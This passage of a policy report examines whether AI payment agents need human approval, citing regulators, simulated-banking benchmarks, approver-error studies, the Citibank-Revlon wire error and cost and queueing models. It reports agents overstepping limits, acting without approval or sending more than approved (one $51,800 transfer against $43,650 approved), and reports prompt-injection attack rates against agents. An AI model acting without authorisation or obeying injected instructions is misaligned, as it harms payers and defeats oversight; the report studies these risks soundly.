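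The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, wants a stricter rule than human approval. It argues that agents shouldn't have access to financial accounts yet because they are too poor at resisting prompt injection, such as instructions hidden in an email. FedScoop quotes the institute's warning that a successful attack could empty an account. Banks also have a commercial reason to keep other companies' agents away from their customers, but the security concern is serious.

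The Business Times' *AI agents not something to be 'let loose' on customers' life savings* reports that major American banks have already blocked or restricted outside agents, and that some are changing their user agreements to make customers responsible for what their agents do. For now, American customers will learn more from their account agreements than from federal law about whether an agent may pay without their approval.

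### The IMF note

In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) argue directly for human approval of some payments. The International Monetary Fund published their note in April, but the views are their own. They reason that agents are unpredictable, while payment systems have to apply the same rules every time. They see the main danger in letting agents make irreversible payments without proper controls.

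Their answer is to divide the work into three layers:

- **Intent and orchestration.** The agent works out what the user wants, compares options and turns its plan into a structured payment request.
- **Control and authorisation.** Software with fixed rules checks the request against the user's mandate, spending limits, sanctions lists and other conditions. It either authorises the payment or sends the request back.
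- **Settlement.** The rail carries out the authorised payment exactly as instructed.

Suppose the American building firm's mandate allows payments of up to $10,000 to suppliers on a list. The second layer would allow the genuine $9,400 invoice to be paid and stop a forged one with a stranger's account number. It would also allow the genuine invoice to be paid twice, unless someone had written a rule against duplicates. Fixed rules are predictable, but they catch only the errors that the people who wrote them thought of.

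The three layers don't include a person by default. Davidovic and Tourpe add one as a further safeguard, and say high-risk or high-value transactions should require human approval or intervention. They suggest thresholds above which someone must approve, screens on which staff can follow agents' decisions, and a manual override. Their reasoning depends on the finality of payments. They don't propose a dollar threshold, and they describe the note as a framework for discussion, so a bank shouldn't treat it as a draft rule.

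They also recommend "kill switches" that stop an agent before it can do more damage. These switches need careful design, because an attacker who gained control of one could use it to block legitimate payments. They prefer several switches with graduated responses, such as containing one faulty agent, over a single switch that shuts everything down.

The note also describes weaknesses of human approval. According to a footnote, approval isn't sufficient by itself, particularly when there is little time or when failures come in clusters. If a software fault produces 300 wrong payments in a minute, a manager faced with 300 approval requests would struggle to find the cause. Davidovic and Tourpe also cite the Bank of England's concern that waiting for approval could increase liquidity risk, the risk that money isn't available where and when it is needed. A bank that moves funds between accounts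 to cover its outgoing payments could run short in one of them while a transfer waits for an employee's approval.

A person who reviews payments one at a time cannot see some problems. Agents built on similar models may all decide to move money at the same moment, which could strain banks' liquidity and congest payment systems even if each payment is correct and each approver is right to allow it. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined this danger in November, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

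### Singapore

Singapore has gone further than most countries in writing guidance specifically for AI agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority, which covers technology in all industries, issued a voluntary framework in January 2026. Under the framework, organisations should limit what their agents can do and which tools and data they can reach. Davidovic and Tourpe highlight its advice to define significant checkpoints at which a person must approve an agent's actions. The framework gives making payments as an example of an irreversible action that may call for such a checkpoint. It is aimed at organisations that deploy agents, so it is most relevant to a bank's own agents.

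The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, has proposed separate guidelines on AI risk. The draft covers AI agents, and the consultation closed in January (Ang and Samynathan, *Fintech 2026*, 2026). MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, told The Business Times that it would not rush out prescriptive rules in such a fast-moving field (*人工智能改写游戏规则，金融科技开启新篇章*, 2026).

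In July, MAS and a group of financial companies also published a white paper on safeguards for AI agents while they are operating. It covers how to authorise and record an agent's actions and when to refer them to a person. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes the white paper as an industry-developed framework.

In *Advancing the Future of Finance* (2026), his speech at the Singapore FinTech Festival on 19 November, Chia advised people not to give agents their banking logins. According to The Straits Times' *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, he said a bank can't tell whether an agent using a customer's login has her full authorisation, or whether it is following her instructions. He wants controls to become stronger as an agent gets more discretion and its actions have more impact.

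The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* reports that MAS plans to develop a "know your agent" protocol, which would show a bank who an agent represents, what authority and mandate it has, and how reliable it is. The bank could then set terms for the agent and give it a dedicated secure channel. MAS will also set up trials with digital money, including one in which an agent would monitor a company's cash and upcoming bills and decide when to move funds. The company would set the agent's mandate, and the bank would set the controls and the terms for accepting each instruction.

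MAS is warning customers against today's informal methods while it prepares a safer way for agents to pay. The proposed arrangement would let a bank require a person's approval above a certain sum, but it doesn't depend on a person approving every payment. MAS chairman Gan Kim Yong similarly said the day before Chia's speech that agents must operate within defined authority and limits, and that institutions and enterprises remain accountable for them, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing*.

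### Is a mandate enough?

Some companies and officials think a person should set limits in advance and leave individual payments to the agent. Google's AP2 protocol offers this option. Mastercard and Google have since developed Verifiable Intent, which sends the user's original instructions through the payment network with the transaction. The FCA's Mills Review also expects agents to act within agreed limits.

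GoCardless's *AI Adoption Plan* (2026) lists identity, mandate, consent and revocability as the guardrails that keep an agent acting on the customer's behalf. GoCardless doesn't claim outright that these make human approval unnecessary. It sells payment services, so it benefits if customers and regulators trust agents.

The argument for mandates has a precedent in how people delegate to each other. Ravi Menon, who used to run MAS, observed in November that a family office doesn't approve every trade its outside investment manager makes. He thinks an AI agent should have boundaries at least as tight as the manager's. Wei You Pan of the software company MongoDB argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that a person who has to confirm every payment loses much of the benefit of having an agent. He cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight accounted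 for 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. He would still involve people when the value is high and the payment is hard to reverse, such as in a large transfer to a new payee.

Participants in the Clifford Chance meeting thought that a well-scoped mandate settles many later questions about liability. But they doubted that consumers would always understand what they had agreed to, especially consumers who gave permission in an open-ended conversation with an agent. A standard form with preset limits would be clearer, though it could restrict the agent too much for it to be very useful. Participants were also unsure that agents would stay within their mandates, so it matters that separate software enforces the limits.

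Menon's advice includes the exception that users should never give an agent standing access to anything if it could cause damage that it can't undo (The Business Times, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*, 2026). Taken literally, that would rule out a standing mandate for instant payments to strangers. It would be less of an obstacle to a mandate that covers only regular suppliers, who can usually send a mistaken payment back.

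Revocability, one of GoCardless's four guardrails, also protects payers less on an instant rail. If the American building firm's owner cancels her agent's mandate at 7:05 on Friday evening, she stops later payments but not the $9,400 that left at 7:01.

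## How often do agents err, and how often do approvers notice?

AI agents still make many errors on simulated banking tasks, including wrong amounts, double charges and payments sent before anyone approved them. People asked to approve or check an agent's work also miss many errors. In three recent experiments, they caught 14%, 39% and 60% of the problems researchers planted. None of these experiments involved real bank payments, so they are only a rough guide to what the building firm's owner would notice on her phone.

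Both rates matter because prior approval prevents a loss only when the agent makes an error and the approver catches it.

### Errors in simulated banking work

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four current models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks. Each model attempted every task eight times, for 1,600 attempts in total. The tasks include reconciling accounts, paying suppliers and settling loans. In half of them, the agent gets one assignment and works alone (single-turn); in the rest, it works with a simulated employee who supplies information and sometimes changes the instructions (multi-turn).

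An attempt is a full pass only if the agent meets every requirement. The last column covers nine multi-turn tasks that required the agent to get approval before acting, and counts only attempts in which the agent acted.

| Model | Full passes, single-turn | Full passes, multi-turn | Tasks passed in all eight attempts | Attempts that broke the approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55% | 42.5% | 13 of 50 | 13 of 63 |
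| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42% | 44% | 8 of 50 | 11 of 61 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 36.5% | 1 of 50 | 17 of 64 |
| Grok 4.7 | 34% | 36.5% | 1 of 50 | 0 of 67 |

The results over repeated attempts are probably the most useful for a bank, which would give an agent the same kind of work thousands of times. Grok completed 22 of the 25 multi-turn tasks at least once in eight attempts, but it completed none of them every time. A bank that watched one successful demonstration could easily overestimate the agent's reliability.

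An agent can fail a task without making a wrong payment. In one equipment-financing task, 31 of 32 attempts lost marks because the agent overwrote an earlier review note. But in five of its eight attempts at the same task, Claude Opus 5.5 also paid two suppliers their full outstanding balances, $32,800 in total, when the bank had authorised instalments of $11,480.

In another task, the agent had to credit a customer for two returned payments and collect the processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, it deducted the fees from the credits and then charged them again separately. In 23 of those attempts, the customer ended up $344.20 short.

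Some errors are hard for an approver to spot because the total is correct. When the agents had to divide $40,000 among three business partners, Gemini and Grok got the shares wrong in 15 of 16 attempts. One partner received $165 too much and the other two received too little, but the payments still added up to $40,000.

In 41 of 255 attempts (16%), the agent acted without approval or used a different amount from the one approved. Gemini once transferred $51,800 when it had approval for only $43,650, even though it had found that a revised request was still pending. The simulated bank's systems carried out the transfer, which shows why the software that releases payments has to enforce approval itself.

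There is less evidence on wrong payees. In one task, the agent had to hold some funds and then arrange for someone to verify the payee. GPT-6.1 Sol arranged the verification in all eight of its attempts, but the other three models did so in four of their combined 24.

### Scams and hidden instructions

An agent can also pay the wrong person because it trusts a fraudulent website. *ScamWorld* (2026) tested agents on such sites. The agents identified 97% of the scam sites when researchers asked them directly whether a site was a scam. When they had an ordinary task to do on a site, they stopped and reported it in only 75% of attempts. The two tests used different instructions, so the gap doesn't prove that agents recognised a scam and carried on.

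In tests on three models, a one-sentence warning in the user's request raised detection by 25 percentage points, while completion of tasks on legitimate sites fell by 3 points.

Agents' resistance to hidden instructions varies widely between products. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company, which makes the Claude models, commissioned from the testing firm Trajectory Labs. A successful attack could have led to harms such as financial fraud or leaked data. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with an automatic check on their actions. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with a similar check and 19.03% with full access.

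Anthropic has a stake in this comparison, and OpenAI has since updated its check. The attacks were optimised against an older Claude model, so a criminal who adapted them to a newer one might succeed more often.

### How well do these tests represent a bank?

Rupawalla warns that his results describe his own tasks rather than banking in general. Many of those tasks combine several records, permissions and payments, while the building firm's agent may mostly pay the same few suppliers. Its error rate on those invoices could be much lower. But a real bank has far more records than a simulated one, and they may contradict each other in ways the simulation's designer didn't think of.

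The scoring also depended partly on AI. Grok 4.7 played the simulated employee, and GPT-6.1 Sol graded much of the work, including its own. As a check, Claude Opus 5.5 graded the same attempts and agreed with GPT-6.1 Sol about 98% of the time on whether an attempt fully passed. This suggests the grading was consistent, but both models could have made the same mistakes.

*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports that the software around a model changes how well the model complies with banking conduct rules, and that the effect differs between models. A bank would therefore have to test the whole system it plans to use, including that software.

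No bank seems to have published how often its own agent pays the wrong account, sends the wrong amount or pays twice. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes how a digital bank's payment agent extracts the details of a transfer from a customer's message and checks, for instance, that the amount isn't zero, but it doesn't give an error rate. Data is lacking partly because such agents are still rare, as the Bank of England's survey found.

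### What approvers miss

The largest test of human approval comes from software development, where users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to act. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that people are careless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests.

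Someone approving payments would probably do better than the testers, who worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. The building firm's owner would be approving $9,400 of her firm's money. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most approval requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so the results may understate how well people do. The decline over a session seems more likely to carry over to payments, because an owner with 60 invoices to approve would also get tired.

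People can miss errors even when they try to check. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that the standard tests didn't reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory test. Many of these checks were too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. A bookkeeper might similarly confirm that the amount on an invoice matches but never compare the account number with last month's.

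The participants' confidence was a poor guide to their success. When they failed to fix a defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time. Time was a better guide, as they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Because people who miss an error are often confident, an "Are you sure?" prompt on an approval screen is unlikely to help much.

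*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) covers a situation closer to a bank customer's. In the study, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked those seven actions 59.6% of the time. About a third of them let the agent buy $12 travel insurance or a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had asked for.

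Some participants may have liked the idea of insurance, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake. But these errors were easier to spot than many payment errors, because the screen accurately described what the agent was about to do, whereas a fraudster's account number looks much like a supplier's.

A better display may not solve the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. The final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. In an earlier round, one participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had put three items in an online shopping cart, although the cart contained only two.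 This supports showing approvers the payment order itself.

These findings fit other research on how people rely on automated advice. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) had 248 people supervise agents on six everyday tasks, including credit card payments. Participants' involvement helped when the agent had a good plan, but a plan that only seemed plausible could lead them to trust the agent when they shouldn't. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

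### Do payers heed fraud warnings?

Banks have much more experience with warning people about their own payments. NAB (2023), one of Australia's largest banks, reported that customers abandoned 12% of payments after a real-time prompt in its app. According to iTnews' *NAB prompts lead customers to reconsider $50m in payments*, the bank's fraud system runs a check when a customer first enters a payee, and the prompt warns her if the payment looks out of place. From October 2024 to March 2025, NAB customers abandoned more than A$195 million of payments after an alert.

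These figures from a live bank show that some people stop when they see a warning, but they don't show how many scams the warnings prevented. If one in 50 of the payments that triggered a prompt was a scam, and customers abandoned every scam payment, five out of six abandoned payments would have been genuine. Some customers may also have made the payment later, after checking it or through another bank.

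Finextra's *Banks' scam warnings failing to stop their customers taking risks* reports a survey in which two in three people in the UK said they didn't pay attention to the scam warnings they clicked through. The survey came from Tunic Pay, a company with an interest in the problem, and people's accounts of their own habits aren't very reliable.

A specific warning may work better when an agent has misread an invoice than when a fraudster has deceived the payer. The fraudster may have told the payer to expect a warning and ignore it, but nobody has prepared the agent's owner to believe the wrong account number. There appear to be no public figures on how bank customers respond to warnings about payments that an agent has prepared.

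### Citibank and Revlon

The best-known failure of payment approval involved wire transfers and no AI. In August 2020, Citibank was handling payments on a loan from hundreds of lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon. The bank meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Instead, it sent almost $900 million, mostly its own money, and repaid the whole loan.

The mistake came from a workaround. Some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a new one, and Citibank wanted to pay everyone the interest due so far. In Flexcube, the bank's loan software, staff had to enter this as if Revlon were repaying the loan in full, then redirect the principal (the sum originally borrowed) to an internal account so that it stayed in the bank. *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough*, an article by the law firm Cadwalader, explains that Flexcube released any payment as an external wire unless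 someone overrode the default.

To override it for the principal, staff had to fill in three fields, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund". They filled in only the first.

Citibank used a "six-eye" procedure, in which one contractor entered the payment, a second contractor checked it and a Citibank manager gave final approval. All three believed that the first field was enough. Before the payment went out, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, without the amount. The warning looked normal because staff were expecting to send the interest.

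The approvers checked whether the settings matched what they believed was correct. They could approve the transfer without having to confront the fact that over a hundred times the intended sum was about to leave the bank. If the warning had shown the total next to the $7.8 million that Citibank meant to pay, one of them would probably have stopped.

Citibank found the error the next day. More than 20 hours passed before it told the lenders, according to *QE Trial Team Secures Win for Revlon Lenders* (2021) by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that represented some of them. Some lenders agreed to return about $385 million, according to Choate (2022), another law firm. The others had received more than $500 million and refused to return it.

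Citibank sued and at first lost. In February 2021, the trial court held in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* that the lenders could keep the money, because they were owed it and had no notice of the mistake when it arrived. An appeals court overturned the decision in September 2022. Law360's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win in $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022) explains that Revlon's debt wasn't due yet, and the sudden repayment was strange enough that the lenders should have suspected a mistake. Citibank had settled with all ten remaining lenders by mid-December 2022, two years and four months after the payment, according to Law360's case page, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

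The Citibank case shows that extra approvers add little if they all share the same misunderstanding. If three people each had an independent 40% chance of catching an error, at least one of them would catch it 78% of the time. Citibank's three approvers had the same wrong belief about the software, so the second and third checks added much less than independent checks would have. A single case can't show how often human approval fails, especially since the errors that Citibank's procedure caught never made the news.

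The same thing could happen if two employees both relied on a repair agent's explanation of why it had changed a payment.

The Citibank case is relevant to instant payments despite the size of the sum. The money went to hundreds of lenders, so the average payment would have fitted under FedNow's $10 million limit, and a cap on each payment doesn't stop an error that a system repeats several hundred times.

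### Would people do better if they approved fewer payments?

One response is that banks should ask for approval less often. If the building firm's owner had to approve only a few unusual payments each week, she might check them properly.

Anthropic's data offer some support. Its testers caught about three times as many dangerous commands early in a session as after 50 requests. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Plans are rarer and more substantial, though people may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud* suggests that showing fewer warnings, and aiming them at high-risk payments, could overcome habit and fatigue.

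Approvers could catch more errors overall if they were asked to review fewer payments, even though some payments would go out unreviewed. Suppose an approver catches 5% of errors when she has to approve every payment and 17% when she approves only a few. She then catches more errors by reviewing selectively as long as the selected payments contain at least 30% of all errors. That seems achievable for errors that make a payment look unusual, such as a new account number. But these percentages come from coding, and even at the higher rate she would miss about five in six errors in the payments she reviews.

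Yan's experiment gives the idea less support. In one group, a model let routine actions through, so participants decided on ten actions instead of 18, including all seven unrequested ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% in the group that decided on every action. A third group set its own rules in advance and received about 11 requests on average, but blocked only about 40%. Most of its members had chosen to be asked case by case, and then approved the actions when asked.

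This was a weak test of fatigue, because 18 requests aren't enough to exhaust anyone and the session lasted only about 11 minutes. Still, it suggests that cutting the number of requests won't by itself make people more careful.

Attention may also fade faster than the reply assumes. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had obviously failed, but only one of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. The second group contained six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, an approver who sees three unusual payments a week, nearly all of them genuine, would have little to keep her alert.

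Selective approval also depends on errors looking unusual. If an agent pays a regular supplier $9,400 twice, the account and amount are both familiar, so a filter for unusual payments may miss the duplicate. Approvers can also miss errors that do look unusual, as three people did when they approved the highly unusual Revlon payment.

What the approver sees probably matters as much as how often she is asked. In the coding study, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, and they recognised it in 30 of them. They had looked for that evidence themselves, so they may have been the more careful reviewers. Still, their success suggests showing the approver the revealing fact directly. The building firm's owner would know what to check if the prompt read "This account number differs from the one you paid last month" instead of "Approve payment of $9,400?" No published trial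 seems to have compared the two kinds of prompt for payments that an agent prepared.

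## When is approval before execution worth the wait?

Prior approval is worth the wait when the loss it is likely to prevent is larger than the harm caused by the delay. It suits a £20,000 payment to a new account for an invoice due next week, but is a poor fit for a £60 wage advance on a Saturday night, because the worker wants the money now and even a total loss would be small.

The main alternative to approval before execution is to review the payment after the bank has sent it. The reviewer may find the same errors, but the payer then has to get the money back, which is often difficult with instant payments.

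### The break-even amount

Suppose a person checks every payment an agent makes, and the payer only has to choose whether she does so before or after the bank sends it. The choice depends on five quantities:

- A, the amount of the payment
- p, the chance that the payment is wrong
- d, the share of wrong payments that the reviewer catches
- s, the recovery share for errors she finds later
- w, the cost of delaying the payment for approval

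With prior approval, the payer loses money only on errors the reviewer misses, which cost p × (1 − d) × A on average. The payer also bears the cost of delay, w. With later review, the payer loses the same amount on missed errors, plus whatever doesn't come back from the errors she finds, which is p × d × A × (1 − s). The missed errors cancel out, so prior approval is better when:

p × d × A × (1 − s) > w

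This assumes that a check costs the same and catches the same share of errors at either time.

Suppose p is 0.2%, d is 60% and w is £1. None of these values was measured on real bank payments, and 60% is about the best result in the three experiments on human approvers. If the payer usually gets back 90% of a wrong payment, prior approval is better for payments above about £8,333. If the payer gets back only 20%, the break-even amount falls to about £1,042.

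The break-even threshold falls eightfold because the share of a wrong payment that is never recovered rises from 10% to 80%. Even if no money came back, the threshold would be £833, so irreversibility alone doesn't justify holding a £50 payment for approval.

Both recovery shares can occur on the same payment rail, depending on who received the money. If the delay costs $1, the building firm's $9,400 invoice is above both thresholds.

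The threshold is very sensitive to the other figures:

| Change from the example | Break-even if 90% comes back | Break-even if 20% comes back |
|---|---|---|
| None | £8,333 | £1,042 |
| Errors are ten times rarer (p = 0.02%) | £83,333 | £10,417 |
| Errors are ten times more common (p = 2%) | £833 | £104 |
| The reviewer catches only 14% of errors | £35,714 | £4,464 |
| The reviewer catches 90% of errors | £5,556 | £694 |
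| The delay costs £10 | £83,333 | £10,417 |

A single threshold for all payments is therefore crude. If 2% of payments to new accounts are wrong and 20% of the money lost comes back, approval is worthwhile above £104. If 0.02% of payments to regular suppliers are wrong and 90% comes back, the threshold is £83,333, which is 800 times as high.

### When a check costs money

The formula compares two kinds of review, but a payer can also skip human review for small payments. Suppose each review costs £3 in staff time, and errors in unreviewed payments are never recovered.

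If 90% of a wrong payment usually comes back, the cheapest choice is no check below £2,778, later review between £2,778 and £8,333, and prior approval above that. If only 20% comes back, later review is never the cheapest choice, because it recovers an average of only 24p for every £1,000 the agent pays out. No check is then cheapest below £3,333, and prior approval is cheapest above it.

A bank that replaces prior approval with a morning check of every instant payment could end up paying staff to find losses it can't recover. The check may still help find faults in the agent or meet audit requirements.

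Staff time can easily be the largest expense, as in McKinsey's example of a bank's customer-service agent. The Business Times article that cited McKinsey calls for evidence on where checks catch material problems and where they only add delay. A bank could also use that evidence to replace the illustrative values of p and d with its own.

### When the later reviewer catches more

Reviewers may catch more errors after a payment than before it. An owner who approves invoices on her phone in the evening might catch 40% of errors, while her bookkeeper, working from the bank statement and purchase orders the next morning, might catch 60%.

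If 90% of the money in the wrong payments the bookkeeper catches is recovered, the bookkeeper's later review saves 54% of all the money in wrong payments, compared with 40% for the owner's approval. Later review is then better for payments of any size, even if approval causes no delay. If only 20% is recovered, later review saves 12%, and the owner's approval, though a weaker check, is better for payments above about £1,786.

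If the owner had the bookkeeper's information at seven, she might catch as much as he does, and catch it before the money leaves the account.

### Errors that repeat

The formula treats each payment separately, but software can make the same mistake hundreds of times. Munday (2026) is concerned that agents may retry transactions in unexpected ways or generate excessive payment requests, and also expects them to make more payments, and smaller ones. The post, *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, appeared on the Bank of England's staff blog and gives the author's own views.

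The agent that overpays 300 contractors might instead overpay each of them by £80 because it misread a new pay rate. With the original figures and 20% recovery, prior approval of a payment that could lose £80 saves less than 8p on average, so checking each payment isn't worthwhile. But one misreading makes all 300 payments wrong, for a total loss of £24,000. If the chance of such a misreading is 0.2%, a single approval of the whole batch saves about £23 on average.

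The approver could catch this error by comparing the pay rate with the contract and checking a few payments, without reading all 300 lines. That works well for a fault that affects every payment. But if one payment in ten is wrong, a random sample of five has only a 41% chance of including a wrong one.

Repeated errors also make a prompt review after execution more valuable. If an agent sends 30 wrong payments an hour from eleven at night, it will have sent 300 by nine the next morning. A reviewer who checks the first 30 at midnight can stop the other 270, which has the same effect on those payments as prior approval.

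### Losses the payer cannot afford

The break-even amount minimises average losses, which is a reasonable aim for a large bank that makes millions of payments, but a small firm may care more about avoiding a single disastrous loss.

Suppose a firm has £60,000 in its account and owes £40,000 in wages on Friday. Its agent is about to pay a regular supplier £50,000. With an error chance of 0.02% and 90% recovery, the payment is well below the £83,333 threshold, and prior approval would save only 60p on average. But if the money goes to the wrong account and takes three weeks to come back, the firm can't pay its staff.

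A firm whose AI agent sends instant payments could decide that it can't bear a loss above £20,000 and have a person approve any payment that takes the day's total past that sum. A £20,000 limit on each payment wouldn't be enough, because the agent could send three payments of £15,000 without approval.

Approval reduces the risk without removing it. If the firm makes 50 large payments a year, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 1%. An approver who catches 60% of errors brings this down to about 0.4%.

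### Correct payments that the approver refuses

Approvers also stop payments they should let through. Out of 10,000 payments at the original error rate, 20 are wrong and the approver catches 12. If she also refuses 1% of the correct ones, she stops about 100 of them, or about eight for every error she catches.

If each mistaken refusal costs £20 in late fees and phone calls, mistaken refusals add about 20p to the average cost of approving a payment. With 20% recovery, this raises the break-even amount from £1,042 to about £1,250. If each refusal costs £200, perhaps because a contractor stops work, the break-even amount rises to about £3,120.

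Telling the approver to be more suspicious doesn't solve this, because she will probably refuse more correct payments as well as more wrong ones. Letting her ask a question before she refuses may help, but it delays the payment further.

### How long payments wait in a queue

For a bank with a review team, the delay depends on how many payments need review and how quickly staff can check them. Suppose agents produce 600 payments an hour, the bank's software sends 5% of them to reviewers, and each review takes four minutes on average. The team then receives 30 payments an hour, and each reviewer can handle 15.

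Two reviewers are too few, even though they can check 30 payments an hour, the average rate at which payments arrive. Because payments arrive irregularly, the reviewers are sometimes idle, and they have no spare capacity to make up that time when six payments arrive together. Over a long enough period, the waits grow without limit.

A standard model of queues, known as M/M/c, shows what a third reviewer changes. It assumes that payments arrive at random and independently, that review times vary randomly around their average, and that the next free reviewer takes the payment that has waited longest. The load, a, is the number of reviewers the work would keep constantly busy, which here is 2. With three reviewers, the chance that a new payment finds them all busy is:

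X ÷ (1 + a + a²/2 + X), where X = (a³/6) × 3/(3 − a)

With a load of 2, X is 4 and the chance of waiting is 4/9, or 44%. Dividing that chance by the team's spare capacity of 45 − 30 = 15 payments an hour gives a mean wait of about 1.8 minutes, or 5.8 minutes including the review.

Some payments wait much longer than the average. About 3.6% wait more than ten minutes for a reviewer, which is roughly one payment an hour. Small changes can also overload the team:

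| Reviewers | Share sent to people | Average review | Mean wait before the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 4 minutes | No stable queue |
| 3 | 5% | 4 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| 4 | 5% | 4 minutes | 0.3 minutes |
| 3 | 7% | 4 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| 3 | 5% | 6 minutes | No stable queue |
| 4 | 5% | 6 minutes | 3.1 minutes |

If a bank's filter refers 7% of payments for review instead of 5%, the average wait becomes nearly ten times longer. More careful reviews have a similar effect. When the queue grows, a manager can shorten the wait by asking for faster reviews, but judging by the coding study, the team will probably catch fewer errors.

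The model also understates the problem of faulty agents, because it assumes that payments arrive independently. If a fault sends 100 extra payments to the team at once, the team, with spare capacity for 15 an hour, needs almost seven hours to clear the backlog. A reviewer who notices the pattern should be able to hold the whole group instead of working through it one payment at a time.

In the euro area, the ten-second rule means that a bank can run such a queue only for drafts or its own payments.

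### Nights and weekends

Suppose the volume falls to 60 payments an hour at night, and three of them need a review. One reviewer can handle these with a mean wait of about one minute, but she is busy for only 12 minutes an hour.

At £30 an hour, the three daytime reviewers cost £3 per payment checked, as assumed earlier, and the night reviewer costs £10. With 20% recovery, the higher night cost raises the amount above which prior approval is cheaper than no check from £3,333 to £9,167. With 90% recovery, it is cheaper for the day team to check payments below £66,667 after they have gone than for the night reviewer to approve them first.

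Staffing one desk at all hours takes more than four people, because a week has 168 hours and four people working 40 hours each cover only 160, even if nobody takes a holiday. A bank that already has a fraud team working overnight could have that team review the transfers, which would cost much less than adding a separate shift. The team would need access to invoices and account records as well as fraud alerts.

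A small business has nobody to approve payments overnight. If its owner sleeps from eleven to seven and the agent prepares payments evenly through those hours, the payments wait an average of four hours before she wakes up. Adding reviewers at the bank can't shorten the wait, because only the firm can say what it owes. The firm has to choose between holding night-time payments until morning and giving the agent a mandate to send some of them.

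Weekends make both choices more extreme, because drafts may wait until Monday and the recovery share for errors already sent is probably lower.

### Which payments can wait

The harm from delaying a payment often increases in jumps. If an invoice is due on Thursday, holding the payment on Monday or Tuesday does no harm, but missing the deadline may bring a late fee. For most uses of instant payments, a delay of a few minutes matters much less than an overnight delay.

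| Payment | Wait of about six minutes | Wait until morning |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier invoice due next week | No cost | No cost |
| Goods that the seller releases on payment | Buyer and seller stand around | The sale may fall through |
| Emergency payout, such as a hotel room after a flood | Usually tolerable | The money arrives too late |
| Transfer to cover a bank's outgoing payments | Some customers' payments may fail | Many may fail |

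A short delay in paying a supplier invoice due next week does almost no harm, so even a small chance of catching an error can justify waiting for approval. The firm still has to consider the cost of the check. The firm might do better to approve the payment in the morning and send it the same day.

Approval can be worth the wait even when goods are released on payment. Suppose a lorry and its driver cost £60 an hour while they wait at a warehouse. A six-minute approval costs £6, so with 20% recovery it is worthwhile for payments above £6,250. For a load worth £20,000, the buyer should probably accept the wait. Better still, she can approve the payment before the lorry arrives and let the bank release it when the goods are ready.

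Emergency payouts are usually smaller. With the original figures, prior approval of a £200 payment saves an average of 19p, which wouldn't justify even a trivial delay. If one claim in 20 is fraudulent, the saving rises to £4.80 and a quick check may be reasonable. An overnight hold would still defeat the purpose of the payment for a family that needs a room that night.

### Does waiting for approval create liquidity risk?

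If a bank's share of the joint account behind RTP runs low on a Saturday night, its customers' payments can fail until the bank adds money.

Davidovic and Tourpe link approval delays to liquidity risk and warn that the delays could also make hedging less effective. A hedge is a trade that offsets a possible loss elsewhere. For example, a company that owes $1 million next month might buy the dollars now to fix their price. If the dollar rises by 0.1% while the purchase waits for approval, the company pays the equivalent of $1,000 more.

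Davidovic and Tourpe cite the Bank of England for both warnings, but the source they list doesn't support them. That source is the Bank of England's (2026) summary of three roundtables with regulated firms, and it doesn't mention liquidity, hedging or payment delays. The closest passage says that the rise of agentic AI challenged the concept of a human in the loop.

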